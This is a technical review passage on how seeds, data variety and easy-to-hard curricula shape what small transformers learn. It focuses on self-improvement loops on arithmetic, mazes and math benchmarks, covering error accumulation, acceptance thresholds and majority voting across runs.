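Training data can also steer a model towards an attention pattern that works only on familiar inputs. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed a copying task with a special trigger token. When the trigger appears a second time, the model must repeat the token that followed its first appearance. If the trigger is #, the correct continuation of "a b c # x d e f #" is x.

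In every training sequence, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger equals the number between x and the second trigger. The example has three in each place, so the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer, x, is at position 5. The model can use an *induction head*, which finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it, or a *positional shortcut*, which copies the token at position 5. Both give perfect accuracy in training, but the shortcut fails when the two stretches of filler differ in length.

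Kawata and colleagues prove that the choice depends on how varied the filler lengths are. If a share q_ℓ of the training sequences has filler length ℓ, their measure is

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ)

where the maximum and the sum run over all filler lengths. R is 1 when every sequence has the same filler length. It falls to 0.27 when lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, and to 0.21 for lengths 8 to 13. A lower R means more variety.

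For each filler length, the model learns a separate positional link, such as from position 9 to position 5 or from 11 to 6. Sequences of every length strengthen the same copying rule. R measures the strongest positional link relative to the combined support for copying. With m possible trigger tokens, the model learns to copy in general if R is below a threshold proportional to 1/m. If R is above another threshold of order 1/m, the model fails on some unfamiliar sequences. More triggers make the task harder because they divide the support for copying.

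The proof concerns a one-layer model that takes a single large training step on each of its two weight matrices. All weights start at zero and the data is unlimited, so training involves no randomness and the theorem predicts one outcome for each mixture of lengths. It explains how data affects the choice of mechanism but not why seeds differ. In experiments with a three-layer transformer and ordinary training, more varied data again favoured copying, but the transition was less sharp. Near the threshold, the shortcut and the copying rule have similar support, so small random differences could plausibly decide which one a model learns. Consistent with this, seeds disagreed at intermediate levels of variety in Qin and colleagues' grammar models.

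Varied data can slow learning. In a recall task, Zucchet and colleagues found that repeating the relevant token within a sequence made models learn up to four times faster, and that using some tokens more often across sequences made them learn up to twice as fast. But with too much repetition, models learned strategies that generalised badly, such as picking the most frequent value in the sequence. With less varied data, a run may therefore leave the plateau sooner but learn the wrong attention pattern.

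### Multiplication

For harder arithmetic, the evidence is less direct. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained models to multiply two four-digit numbers, written with the lowest digit first. Counting digits from zero, digit k of the answer is

cₖ = (Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, summing over all pairs with i + j = k

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous digit. Because the carry depends on all the earlier products, the middle digits require the model to combine information from many pairs.

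With ordinary training, the model got fewer than 1% of answers right. It learned the digits near the ends but never the four in the middle, and a larger 12-layer model failed in the same way. A two-layer model reached 100% when its training data included written working that was gradually removed. Its first layer attended to pairs of digits and stored their products at earlier positions, and its second layer collected the products from there. Ordinary training also succeeded when the experimenters added a second training target, the running sum behind each digit.

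Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck without finding the long-range connections it needs. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the format, arguing that the connections are long only because the digits are written in a line. On a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication uses only nearby digits, and a model with 321 parameters is enough.

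Neither result explains why Lee and colleagues' five multiplication models, which wrote out their working, differed so much on 5-by-6 problems. Bai and colleagues studied failure within the training range and compared training methods, not seeds. The better of Lee and colleagues' runs may have learned attention patterns that still worked with one more partial product. One could test this by comparing attention in the good and bad runs, then steering the bad runs towards the good pattern to see whether their 5-by-6 accuracy improves.

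## How one run's errors carry into later rounds

In an unfiltered self-improvement loop, the starting run's mistakes on slightly harder problems become training data for every later model. Zhang and Parkes named this build-up of errors "error avalanching". They warn that it severely damages a model within a few rounds if the labels aren't checked. Even with their checks, accumulated errors eventually ended the training.

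### From n digits to n + 1

Lee and colleagues traced this process on reverse addition by plotting a point for each round. The horizontal axis shows the accuracy of the labels that model Mᵣ₋₁ produced for n-digit sums. The vertical axis shows the accuracy of Mᵣ, which trained on those labels, on sums of n + 1 digits. Most of the points lay below the diagonal. Since Mᵣ labels the next round, this means the next labels were usually less accurate than the current ones.

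Wrong labels explain only part of the fall in accuracy. Sums of n + 1 digits are new to the model, so accuracy could fall a little even if every n-digit label were correct. The plot doesn't separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of longer sums. A small fall doesn't necessarily ruin a loop, since the unfiltered loop reached about 100 digits on this same task, reverse addition.

A simple model shows when small falls add up. Let eᵣ be the share of wrong labels in round r. Suppose that each new length brings a share b of fresh errors, and that each wrong label in one round leads to k wrong labels in the next:

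eᵣ₊₁ = b + k·eᵣ

If k is below 1, the share of wrong labels levels off at b/(1 − k). With b = 0.1% and k = 0.5, it never exceeds 0.2%. If k is above 1, the share grows by more each round. With k = 1.5 and the same b, it is 0.1% in round 1, 1.3% in round 5, 11% in round 10 and 87% in round 15.

These values are invented, and in real training k probably depends on how many errors there are. When Lee and colleagues deliberately added errors, the loop kept working up to a certain error level and failed beyond it. In the simple model, k would be below 1 until errors reached that level and above 1 after that. Two runs with slightly different accuracy on their first labels could then end with very different accuracy, if one started just below the level and the other just above it.

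Labels can also get worse while the model improves. Shin and colleagues trained a model to find the longest stretch of identical symbols in a string, starting with strings of up to 10 symbols. The model then trained on its own unfiltered labels for longer strings, reaching 83 symbols in eight rounds. The accuracy of the newest labels fell from 87.1% to 54.9%. But the starting model got only 37% of 83-symbol strings right, and average accuracy on strings of 11 to 83 symbols rose from 59.8% to 75.9% over the eight rounds. Label accuracy seems to have fallen more because the strings got harder than because the model got worse.

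### Ten starting models

The most direct evidence that the seed affects the loop comes from the ten reverse-addition models that Lee and colleagues split into two groups, above and below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums. Each model had its own seed and its own training set. Each labelled a set of 11-digit sums, then trained on its original data and those labels. The researchers repeated this with five set sizes, from 10,000 to 1,000,000 labels, and tested the resulting models on 11-digit and 12-digit sums. Larger sets led to lower accuracy at both lengths for the models that had started below 98%, but set size had no clear effect on the models that had started above it.

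The number of wrong labels is roughly the size of the set multiplied by the model's error rate:

| Labels in the set | Wrong at 98% accuracy | Wrong at 90% accuracy | Times each label appears in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 77 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8 |
| 500,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 0.8 |

The last column assumes a standard round, in which about 768,000 training examples come from the newest labels. Lee and colleagues kept the total number of 11-digit examples the same for all set sizes, so each label in a smaller set appeared more often.

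The share of wrong examples in training is therefore the same for every set size. With a 90% accurate model, about 77,000 of the 768,000 examples are wrong. These are 1,000 different sums repeated many times in the smallest set, and tens of thousands of different sums in the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of wrong examples causes the extra harm. This may be because a model can memorise 1,000 exceptions, while tens of thousands of different sums with similar mistakes lead it to make those mistakes on other sums too.

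Results from multiplication support the same conclusion. Unfiltered loops that used five times as many self-generated labels per round did worse than loops that used the usual number.

The ten-model experiment lasted only one round, so it doesn't show whether the weaker models would later have collapsed or recovered. The weaker models also trained on worse labels and continued from worse weights. Exchanging labels between weak and strong models would separate these two disadvantages. If a weak model improved when it trained on a strong model's labels, its own labels would be the main problem.

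### Adding errors on purpose

To measure how many errors a self-improvement loop can tolerate, Lee and colleagues added wrong labels to its training data. They first studied the mistakes that models make in reverse addition, using a string-matching program to estimate whether a model had left out a digit or written a wrong one. Most wrong digits were off by one. Mistakes clustered near the end of the answer, where the most significant digits appear in the reversed format.

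They then created four kinds of artificial error:

- a random number of the same length in place of the answer
- changes of one, up or down, to the last three digits
- the removal of one, two or three of the last three digits
- changes of one followed by the removal of digits

They added varying amounts of these errors at the end of round 5 or round 20, let the loop continue for five more rounds, and measured its accuracy. Small amounts did little harm, but beyond a certain level accuracy collapsed. The three kinds modelled on real mistakes reduced accuracy more than random numbers did. The loop tolerated more errors of every kind at round 20 than at round 5.

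The added errors can affect training directly for only a short time. The newest labels make up half of the training examples in a round, but in the next round they join more than 2 million older ones. If the experimenters draw uniformly from these, a set of 50,000 labels supplies only about 1% of the examples. Damage still present five rounds later must therefore come mostly from labels the damaged model produced in the meantime.

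### Why random errors do less harm

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues tested much larger amounts of random error. They trained a model on sums of 1 to 10 digits and took it through eight rounds, up to 18 digits. They then trained it on 19-digit sums after replacing some of the answers with random numbers of the same length. The model still performed well when 80% of the 19-digit answers were random.

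Counting digits helps to explain this. If a share q of the labels are random numbers, the correct digit appears at a given position in 1 − q + q/10 of the labels, and each of the nine wrong digits appears in q/10. (This ignores the leading digit, which can't be 0.) At q = 0.8, the correct digit appears in 28% of the labels and each wrong digit in 8%. A model that learns these frequencies still gives the correct digit the highest probability, so greedy decoding chooses it. The labels contain no information about the answer only when q = 1.

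Errors that shift a digit up or down by one are concentrated on fewer digits. If both directions are equally common, each neighbouring digit appears in q/2 of the affected labels and the correct digit appears in 1 − q of them. Each neighbour becomes more common than the correct digit once q exceeds two-thirds.

A model's own errors can be even more harmful because they depend on the problem. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right but always fails when a carry runs through the last few digits. The new data then contains no correct examples of such sums. Lee and colleagues found that training on self-generated labels gave worse results than training on partly random labels of similar accuracy, with the same number of labels and training steps. The 80% result is therefore a poor guide to how many of its own errors a self-improvement loop can tolerate.

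The position of the errors may also matter. Each round makes the answer one digit longer, and in the reversed format the extra digit comes at the end, where the mistakes cluster. Labels that are too short could teach the model to stop early on longer sums as well. Consistent with this, the share of wrong answers that were too short rose as the sums grew longer.

It is less clear why the loop could absorb more errors in later rounds. The mix of training data doesn't explain it, because the newest labels always make up half of the examples. More likely, the models came to depend less on any single round of labels because they could already add numbers several digits longer than their training examples. As the loop went on, they became at least 99% accurate on more and more lengths beyond those they had trained on.

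### Memorised mistakes

A self-improvement loop doesn't usually correct its old mistakes. Lee and colleagues collected the 19-digit sums that a model had labelled wrongly and tested later models on them. Accuracy on these sums fell as the rounds continued, so further training reinforced the wrong answers. If the experimenters draw uniformly from the older examples, a label appears in training only about once every three rounds after its first round, but this seems to be enough to preserve the mistake.

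Yet the same loop could keep extending to longer sums. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Reason to Rote*. They trained four-layer transformers on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct answers to almost all of the mislabelled sums, although it had never trained on those answers. After about step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still answered nearly all new sums correctly.

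Du and colleagues then passed the values from each layer directly through the model's output layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. For the first digit of the mislabelled sums, the next-to-last layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. The last layer almost always gave the memorised digit. The model was still doing the addition and then replacing the result for particular sums, but for a new sum it had no memorised answer to substitute.

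With more noise, memorised answers can interfere with answers to new problems. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks, which were not transformers, to add numbers modulo 113. When 80% of the training labels were random, memorisation badly distorted the networks' answers to new problems. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new problems was nearly perfect. The networks had learned the rule, but memorisation masked it. A self-improvement loop would not benefit from this hidden rule, because it trains on the answers a network gives.

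In both of these experiments the wrong answers were random, so the networks could fit them only by memorising each one as an exception. The mistakes a model makes in a self-improvement loop resemble each other, and the model may fit many of them by changing how it adds. Each round uses new sums, so a model can't reuse the answers it memorised, but it can repeat a general tendency, such as dropping the last digit. Memorised mistakes therefore need not stop a loop, as long as they remain exceptions.

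### Eighty-four rounds in a row

Going from 16 digits to 100, one digit at a time, takes 84 rounds. If each round independently had a 99% chance of success, 43% of loops would finish (0.99⁸⁴ ≈ 0.43). About 1% would finish if the chance per round were 95%, and 92% would finish if it were 99.9%. For 95% of loops to finish, each round would need a 99.94% chance of success.

Real rounds aren't independent, because each model continues from the weights of the one before. A weakness in the starting model can therefore last for many rounds, and a round with bad labels makes the next more likely to fail. Successful rounds make later failure less likely, since models that have been through more of them can generalise further and tolerate more errors.

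Lasting differences between runs can greatly change the share that finish. Suppose nine runs in ten never fail, while the tenth has a 10% chance of failing in every round. The average chance of success in the first round is again 99%, but 90% of runs finish instead of 43%. All of the failures are in the weak runs, about two-thirds of which fail within ten rounds.

Measuring success in the first round is therefore not enough to predict how many loops will finish. Observing a single successful loop is not enough either, because one loop reaching 100 digits would be unsurprising whether 43% or 90% of loops can do it.

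### How far whole loops get

Measuring this directly would mean putting many runs of one recipe through the same loop and recording where each failed. No published study appears to have done this for problems of increasing difficulty. Lee and colleagues ran whole loops with five models on multiplication and three on mazes, but reported averages. After seven unfiltered rounds of multiplication, the average accuracy on 6-by-6 problems was 13.7%. This could mean that all five models did badly, or that one did fairly well and the others failed completely.

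Shin and colleagues came closest, with 21 loops. They trained three models with different seeds to find routes through a single room drawn on a grid, and saved each model at seven points in its training. They then ran the same twelve-round loop from each saved model, adding one room per round. They labelled the larger grids by combining the model's routes through smaller ones.

| Starting accuracy on one room | Wrong labels for 2 rooms, round 1 | Wrong labels for 13 rooms, round 12 | Final accuracy on 2 to 13 rooms |
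|---|---|---|---|
| 79.9% | 38.1% | 77.1% | 19.4% |
| 99.4% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 80.9% |

The weaker models started about 20 points behind and finished more than 60 behind, but their labels were still better than simple compounding would predict. In the first round, they got 21.4% of the routes through single rooms wrong. If errors in different rooms were independent and this rate never changed, 96% of the 13-room labels would be wrong (1 − 0.786¹³ ≈ 0.96). The models may have improved at single rooms during the loop, or their errors may have clustered in the same grids.

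These loops show how a weak starting model affects later rounds, but the starting models were weak because Shin and colleagues had stopped their training early. A model that is weak because of its random seed might make different errors. The results are also averages over the three seeds, so they don't show how much loops that started from equally trained models differed by the end.

Shin and colleagues also tried Lee and colleagues' schedule for forward addition, adding one digit per round and discarding answers that were too short. They started from two models trained on 3 to 7 digits that were also accurate on eight-digit sums. The models could solve nine-digit sums after the first round, but still nothing longer after 16 rounds. Most labels for sums of ten digits or more were wrong, and a filter based on length can't detect a wrong answer of the right length. Lee and colleagues used the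 same kind of filter but started from models trained on 1 to 10 digits, and their models stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits. Because the training ranges differed, variation between seeds is only one possible reason for the gap.

Some experiments on language models repeat the loop, though with few runs. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports four independent training runs over two rounds, using only answers that had passed a check. Every run gained less in the second round than in the first, and none collapsed.

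In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion weights to delete unneeded files, using only its successful attempts as training data, for up to ten rounds. They compared four training objectives, running each from three starting datasets. A loop stopped early if the model no longer succeeded often enough to supply the next round. With ordinary fine-tuning, all three loops stopped between rounds 6 and 8. With an objective that scales each token's loss by the probability the model already gives it, one loop stopped at round 6, while the other two completed all ten rounds, ending with success rates of 64% and 17.5%.

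Loops with the same objective can therefore end very differently. But Ng and Dodgson used the same training seed throughout, so the seed can't explain the differences, which probably come from the starting data. Their task also stayed equally difficult in every round, and a program checked every attempt. Their loops stopped because the model produced too few successes, whereas an unfiltered addition loop always has enough labels and fails because too many of them are wrong.

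## How good the starting model must be and how large a step it can take

When a verifier discards every wrong answer, a weak starting model produces little training data. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works out how accurate a starting model must be to guarantee that this kind of self-improvement loop will improve it.

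### Training on correct answers only

In each round, the model answers n new questions, where n is the *question budget*. The verifier accepts the correct answers, and the model trains on those. The *acceptance rate* of a question is the chance that the model answers it correctly. The average acceptance rate over all questions is the model's accuracy, x, so about xn answers pass.

A better model therefore gets more training data, which makes the next model better still. Liu and colleagues express this feedback as a lower bound. If the current accuracy is x, the next model's accuracy is very likely to be at least

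F(x) = 1 − γ − c_δν / (c√(x − c_δ′ν)), where ν = 1/√n

The core of the formula is a standard result from learning theory. When a model trains on N examples, the bound on its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Here N is about xn, which gives an error proportional to ν/√x. The other symbols adjust this estimate:

- c_δ = √(2 log(|Π|/δ)), where |Π| is the number of candidate models that training can choose from, and δ is the chance that the error bound fails.
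- c_δ′ = √(log(1/δ′)/2) allows for rounds in which unusually few answers pass. The chance of a round worse than this allowance is δ′.
- c and γ describe how evenly the correct answers are spread. At most a share γ of the questions can have an acceptance rate below c times the model's accuracy.

If the number of questions n were unlimited, ν would be zero, and a single round would take any model, however weak, to an accuracy of 1 − γ. Liu and colleagues point out that real loops don't behave like this, which is why they analyse limited budgets.

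The condition on c and γ means the theory suits models that sample their answers at random. Under greedy decoding, each acceptance rate is either 0 or 1. A model with 15% accuracy would then have no accepted answers for 85% of the questions, so γ would be 0.85 and the formula couldn't guarantee any improvement.

With random sampling, the model can also try each question several times, and the loop keeps the first correct answer. If one attempt has a 10% chance of success, sixteen attempts have an 81% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). More attempts therefore produce more data, especially from questions the model usually gets wrong.

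### A threshold on starting accuracy

A simplified version of the formula shows how the threshold arises. Setting γ and c_δ′ to zero and c_δν/c to 0.3 gives

F(x) = 1 − 0.3/√x

Applying F repeatedly gives the guaranteed accuracy after each round:

| Starting accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | none | none | none |
| 15% | 23% | 37% | 51% | 58% |
| 80% | 66% | 63% | 62% | 62% |

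The guaranteed accuracy stays the same from round to round when F(x) = x, which happens at about 11.5% and 61.9%. From a starting accuracy between these values, it rises towards 61.9%, and from a higher one, it falls towards 61.9%. From a starting accuracy below 11.5%, it falls until the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

The two values are the solutions of x(1 − x)² = 0.3². The left side is never larger than 4/27, its value at x = 1/3. If the constant were above √(4/27), or about 0.385, there would be no solution in this range, and the guarantee wouldn't rise from any starting accuracy. Because the constant is proportional to 1/√n, the question budget controls how wide the range is:

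| Question budget | Constant | Guarantee rises from a start between |
|---|---|---|
| half as many | 0.424 | no starting accuracy |
| as above | 0.300 | 11.5% and 61.9% |
| 4 times as many | 0.150 | 2.4% and 83.6% |
| 16 times as many | 0.075 | 0.6% and 92.2% |

Suppose two seeds of one recipe produce starting models that score 10% and 15% on the first set of harder problems. In the simplified case, the guarantee disappears for the first model and is 61.9% for the second. Two runs that differ by only five points could therefore have very different prospects in a self-improvement loop, even with a perfect verifier. This is an inference from the formula, since Liu and colleagues didn't compare seeds this way. The formula also suggests a remedy, since quadrupling the budget would put both models well inside the range.

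F is only a lower bound on accuracy, so a model that starts at 10% may still improve, and one that starts at 80% need not get worse. The threshold's true position is also uncertain because it depends on |Π|. If Π included every possible setting of a billion 16-bit weights, log|Π| would be about 11 billion, and the guarantee would need more than 100 billion questions per round before it could rise at all. Liu and colleagues argue that the effective number of candidates is much smaller in practice. The formula's numbers are therefore less useful than its shape, which has a lower threshold, an upper limit and a range that widens with the budget.

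### Loops that started too low or too high

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in experiments with language models. They first asked a Llama model with 1 billion weights to find the length of the shortest path between two nodes in small directed graphs. Each round had 5,000 questions, and starting accuracy ranged from 6% to 78%. Accuracy tended to fall from round to round on the easiest sets of questions, while on the hardest it was unstable and sometimes dropped to zero for at least one path length. Improvement often slowed after two rounds, with accuracy still well below 100%.

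In this test, the experimenters kept the same model and varied its starting accuracy by choosing different questions. The four possible answers were equally common, so always giving the same answer would score 25%. A set on which the model scores 6% must therefore consist largely of questions that this particular model gets wrong. Results on such a set may differ from results on a task that is hard in general, or on the same task with a weaker seed.

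Two benchmarks provide a comparison between models. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the other test uses the easy questions from nine topics in DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated problems. The models had to answer without showing any steps, which kept their scores low on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in per cent before the loop and after three rounds:

| Model | GSM8K, start | GSM8K, end | DeepMind Mathematics, start | DeepMind Mathematics, end |
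|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 18.9 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 6.1 | 5.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.4 | 13.6 | 55.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 18.1 | 20.2 | 74.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 27.5 | 30.7 | 85.1 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The two weakest models on GSM8K made no lasting progress there, but they gained more than any others on the easier benchmark. Both are Llama models, and their gains on the easier benchmark make it less likely that something about the Llama family caused the failure on GSM8K. They lost only about four and six questions out of 1,319 on GSM8K, so the loop did little harm.

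Changing the budget gives clearer evidence that a lack of data can hurt, because the starting model stays the same. Qwen3 8B began at 27.5% on GSM8K. With 2,400 questions per round it reached 30.7%, and with 1,200 it reached 28.1%. With only 600, it dropped to 21.6% after one round, even though it would have had about 165 accepted answers to train on, all of them correct. It recovered to just 23.5% by the third round. Allowing sixteen attempts at each of the 2,400 questions raised the final accuracy to 32.9%.

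### When an easy-to-hard order helps

In the loops described so far, every round uses the same kind of question. Liu and colleagues also compare two loops on questions with L levels of difficulty. One trains on level 1 in the first round, level 2 in the second, and so on, while the other trains on an equal mixture of all levels in every round. Both loops have the same budget and are tested equally on all levels.

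Starting with easy questions gives the model more correct answers to train on in the first round. Each move to a harder level then lowers its accuracy, so fewer of its answers are accepted. Ordering the levels by difficulty makes little difference if they are too similar, but if they are too far apart, the model has too few correct answers to learn from when it reaches the next one.

The theory measures the gaps with an exponent β. Accuracy on level i is ((i + 1)/i)^β times accuracy on level i + 1. The full theorem allows the exponent to vary between a lower value β′ and an upper value β, but a single value is enough for an example. With three levels, the simplified constant of 0.3 and a starting accuracy of 15% on the mixture, the guarantees after three rounds are:

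| β | Accuracy on level 1 relative to level 2 | Accuracy on level 2 relative to level 3 | Guaranteed accuracy on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same difficulty) | 1.0 times | 1.0 times | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 60% |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 65% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 47% |
| 2 | 4.0 times | 2.3 times | none |

The best gap in this example depends on the chosen constants, but the rise and fall is general. Liu and colleagues prove that an easy-to-hard order gives a better guarantee when the gaps are moderate and fairly predictable, the starting accuracy lies in a suitable range, and the question budget is large enough. That range closes rapidly as the budget shrinks towards a critical size.

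Experiments on the graph task broadly agreed. The advantage of the easy-to-hard order was usually largest when β′ was between 0.2 and 0.5, meaning that relative accuracy was at least 15% to 41% higher on level 1 than on level 2. For starting accuracies of 35% to 55%, the ordered loop mostly began to beat the mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

On DeepMind Mathematics, Liu and colleagues varied the share of each round's questions that came from that round's own level. In nine of the ten topics they report, the best schedule was between full separation and an equal mixture of levels. In the topic with the largest gain, multi-term addition and subtraction, the best schedule beat the equal mixture by 17 points. It drew about 87% of each round's questions from that round's level and the rest from the other two. Full separation was worse than the equal mixture in four topics, by up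 to 6.6 points for finding the nearest whole-number root.

This evidence is weaker than the count of nine out of ten suggests. Four of the five ordered schedules were compromises, so a compromise would often rank first by chance, and the differences in several topics were no larger than the standard errors. Liu and colleagues also left out topics in which the schedule made little difference.

### How far one round can reach

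Each step in the arithmetic loops makes the problems longer by one or more digits. On copying and reverse addition, models could solve some lengths beyond their training range with over 99% accuracy, and the number of such lengths grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Lee and colleagues call these lengths a "safe range" for choosing the next problems. Because this range grows, the loop could take a step in round 50 that would have ruined it in round 1.

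A growing safe range allows much faster progress. Suppose that a model that has extended its range by k digits can always solve another 0.2k digits safely, where 0.2 is an invented figure. A loop that uses the whole safe range then multiplies k by 1.2 in every round. If the loop added one digit per round for ten rounds and then used the whole safe range, it would go from 16 digits to 100 in 22 rounds, compared with 84 rounds at one digit each. This assumes that the safe range depends on the lengths the model has covered. If it depends on the number of training steps instead, skipping rounds would also slow its growth.

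Lee and colleagues tested a schedule of this kind. After a period of single steps, they drew each round's new problems evenly from every length the model could solve with over 99% accuracy. On both copying and reverse addition, the models reached long inputs in far fewer rounds than with single steps alone.

However, Lee and colleagues found the safe range by checking the model's answers against the correct ones. A real self-improvement loop couldn't do this, and they acknowledge that it would need another way to tell how far the model can safely go. The experiment therefore shows that large steps are possible, but not how a loop could choose their size.

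Choosing the step size is harder when runs differ. Under the 99% rule, the weaker of the ten reverse-addition models, which scored below 98% on 11-digit sums, would have no safe step at the start, while others could take at least one. A fixed schedule based on a good run could therefore move a weaker run on to problems it can't solve reliably. A slower schedule would suit more runs but would need more rounds, and even a one-digit step is too large for some starting models.

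Multiplication needs smaller steps, adding one digit to one operand at a time, because moving straight from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 problems gives poor results. Going from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10 takes 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 40 steps, which fits the 41 rounds that Lee and colleagues report if the initial training counts as round 1. Their faster schedule added an increasing number of operand-length combinations each round and reached perfect accuracy on 10-by-10 problems in 19 rounds. Both schedules used filters to remove wrong labels, so the result doesn't show that an unfiltered loop could move this fast.

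A loop that takes larger steps and finishes in 19 rounds has fewer chances to fail than one that needs 41, but each round is harder for the model. The faster schedule is safer only if the added risk per round is small enough, which depends on how accurately the loop estimates its safe range.

### Starting from a pretrained model

A self-improvement loop can also start from a model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues tested this with reverse addition on two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. They replaced the usual tokens with single characters and trained the models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

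The 3-billion-weight model generalised further beyond its training lengths than the 1-billion-weight model. With the faster schedule, both extended their range in fewer rounds than the 14-million-weight model trained from scratch. Both trained on about 154,000 sums initially (1,200 steps of 128) and about 77,000 in each later round, while the small model trained on about 10 million initially and about 1.5 million in each later round.

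It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from pretraining and how much from size. The Llama models also kept their positional encodings, which the small model lacks. Training a Llama model of the same size from random weights would help separate these causes.

Pretraining could also make runs more alike, since every run would start from the same weights. The seed would still determine the added LoRA weights and the order of the data. The experiment with 80 copies of Qwen2.5 shows that sharing most of the starting weights doesn't always prevent a split, although those copies had lost part of their pretrained weights.

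Lee and colleagues see it as a practical benefit that pretrained models tolerate less precise steps in difficulty. This would matter most outside arithmetic, where no measure of difficulty is as exact as the number of digits.

### Why training needs some easy problems

In the theory of Liu and colleagues, a high acceptance rate means plenty of useful data. But when a verifier checks only the final answer, a model can be right by luck, and training on its successful attempts may then improve it little. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task in which this happens. The paper uses reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own attempts and training makes those with a correct final answer more likely.

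The model receives the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and a starting point on one of them, and has to name the last point of that chain. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and scores 1 if this is the right end. The reliable method is to follow the links forward, but a model that jumps between points at random still finishes at the right end half the time.

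The chance of success from a given starting point is

S = (1 − h)S₀ + h/2

Here h is the chance that the model makes at least one long jump on the way, meaning a move that changes its distance from the end by two or more points. S₀ is its chance of success if it makes none. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to reach either end.

When the end is far away, h is close to 1, and S stays near one half even if the model improves slightly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a long jump at each step and otherwise moves forward. Reducing this chance to 9% raises its success rate by 1.7 points when the end is 5 steps away, from 79.5% to 81.2%, but by only 0.2 points when the end is 50 steps away. On long problems, small improvements therefore barely raise the average reward, even though about half of the model's attempts earn it.

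Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that easy examples solve this problem. In their main result, a share c of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end, and the others start much further away. The training time needed for every step to be a forward one with probability at least 1 − ε is then at most proportional to

n² / (cε²)

Any fixed share of easy problems is enough, though halving the share doubles this limit on training time. The trained model also solves problems that start further from the end than any in training. If there are no easy problems, so that every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

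The theorem covers a single-layer transformer with simplified attention. It assumes that training follows the exact average reward, so data order has no effect and the theorem can't show how much results would differ between seeds. It also assumes that the starting model already prefers forward moves to backward ones by some margin, so training on easy problems doesn't remove the need for a competent starting model. In experiments with fewer simplifications, a model trained on chains of 12 points, using only starts within four steps of the end, solved every test problem, including those that needed 11 steps.

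Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same need for easy examples in two language models with 3 billion weights each. The task was a shuffled list of equations with 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and the model had to find the value of one variable. Difficulty is the length of the longest chain of equations leading to that variable. The table gives accuracy on problems of the highest difficulty, 15, where guessing would give about 50%:

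| Model | Trained on difficulty 15 only | Trained on 1 to 15 | Trained on 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 50.2% | 99.3% | 98.6% |

Both models learned almost nothing from the hardest problems alone, yet nearly mastered them after training only on easier ones. Greater variety alone doesn't explain the benefit, since Qwen2.5 reached 96.8% after training on difficulties 5, 10 and 15, but only 52.9% after training on 13, 14 and 15. Ran-Milo and colleagues report one accuracy for each mixture, so these results don't show whether easy examples also make runs more alike.

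Training only on very easy problems was not enough on this task either, because the resulting models failed on the hardest ones. The arithmetic loops avoid both extremes by mixing the newest problems with older, mostly easier ones.

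## Voting, filtering and other ways to rely less on one run

Comparing the answers that several models with different seeds give to the same problem can reveal likely mistakes, even when nobody knows the correct answer. Models that solve the problem give the same answer, while those that fail may give different ones. Lee and colleagues used such comparisons to keep their multiplication and maze loops from collapsing. They call the method majority voting, although it requires more than a simple majority.

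### How the vote works

The method needs k separately trained models and a threshold τ, the share of models that must agree. It works as follows.

1. Train k models from different seeds on problems with correct answers.
2. For each model, draw a new set of slightly harder problems and let that model answer them.
3. Let the other models answer the same problems.
4. Keep the first model's answer only if at least τk of the k models, including itself, gave exactly the same output.
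5. Train each model on the answers it kept, together with its earlier data, and return to step 2 with harder problems.

For multiplication, Lee and colleagues used five models and a threshold of 0.8, so at least four had to produce the same output. The output includes the written working, so every intermediate step had to match as well as the product. For mazes, they used three models and required all three outputs to match.

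Each model trains only on answers it produced itself. If its answer differs from that of the other four models, it doesn't receive theirs, and the problem drops out of its training set. A weak run therefore gets few new labels.

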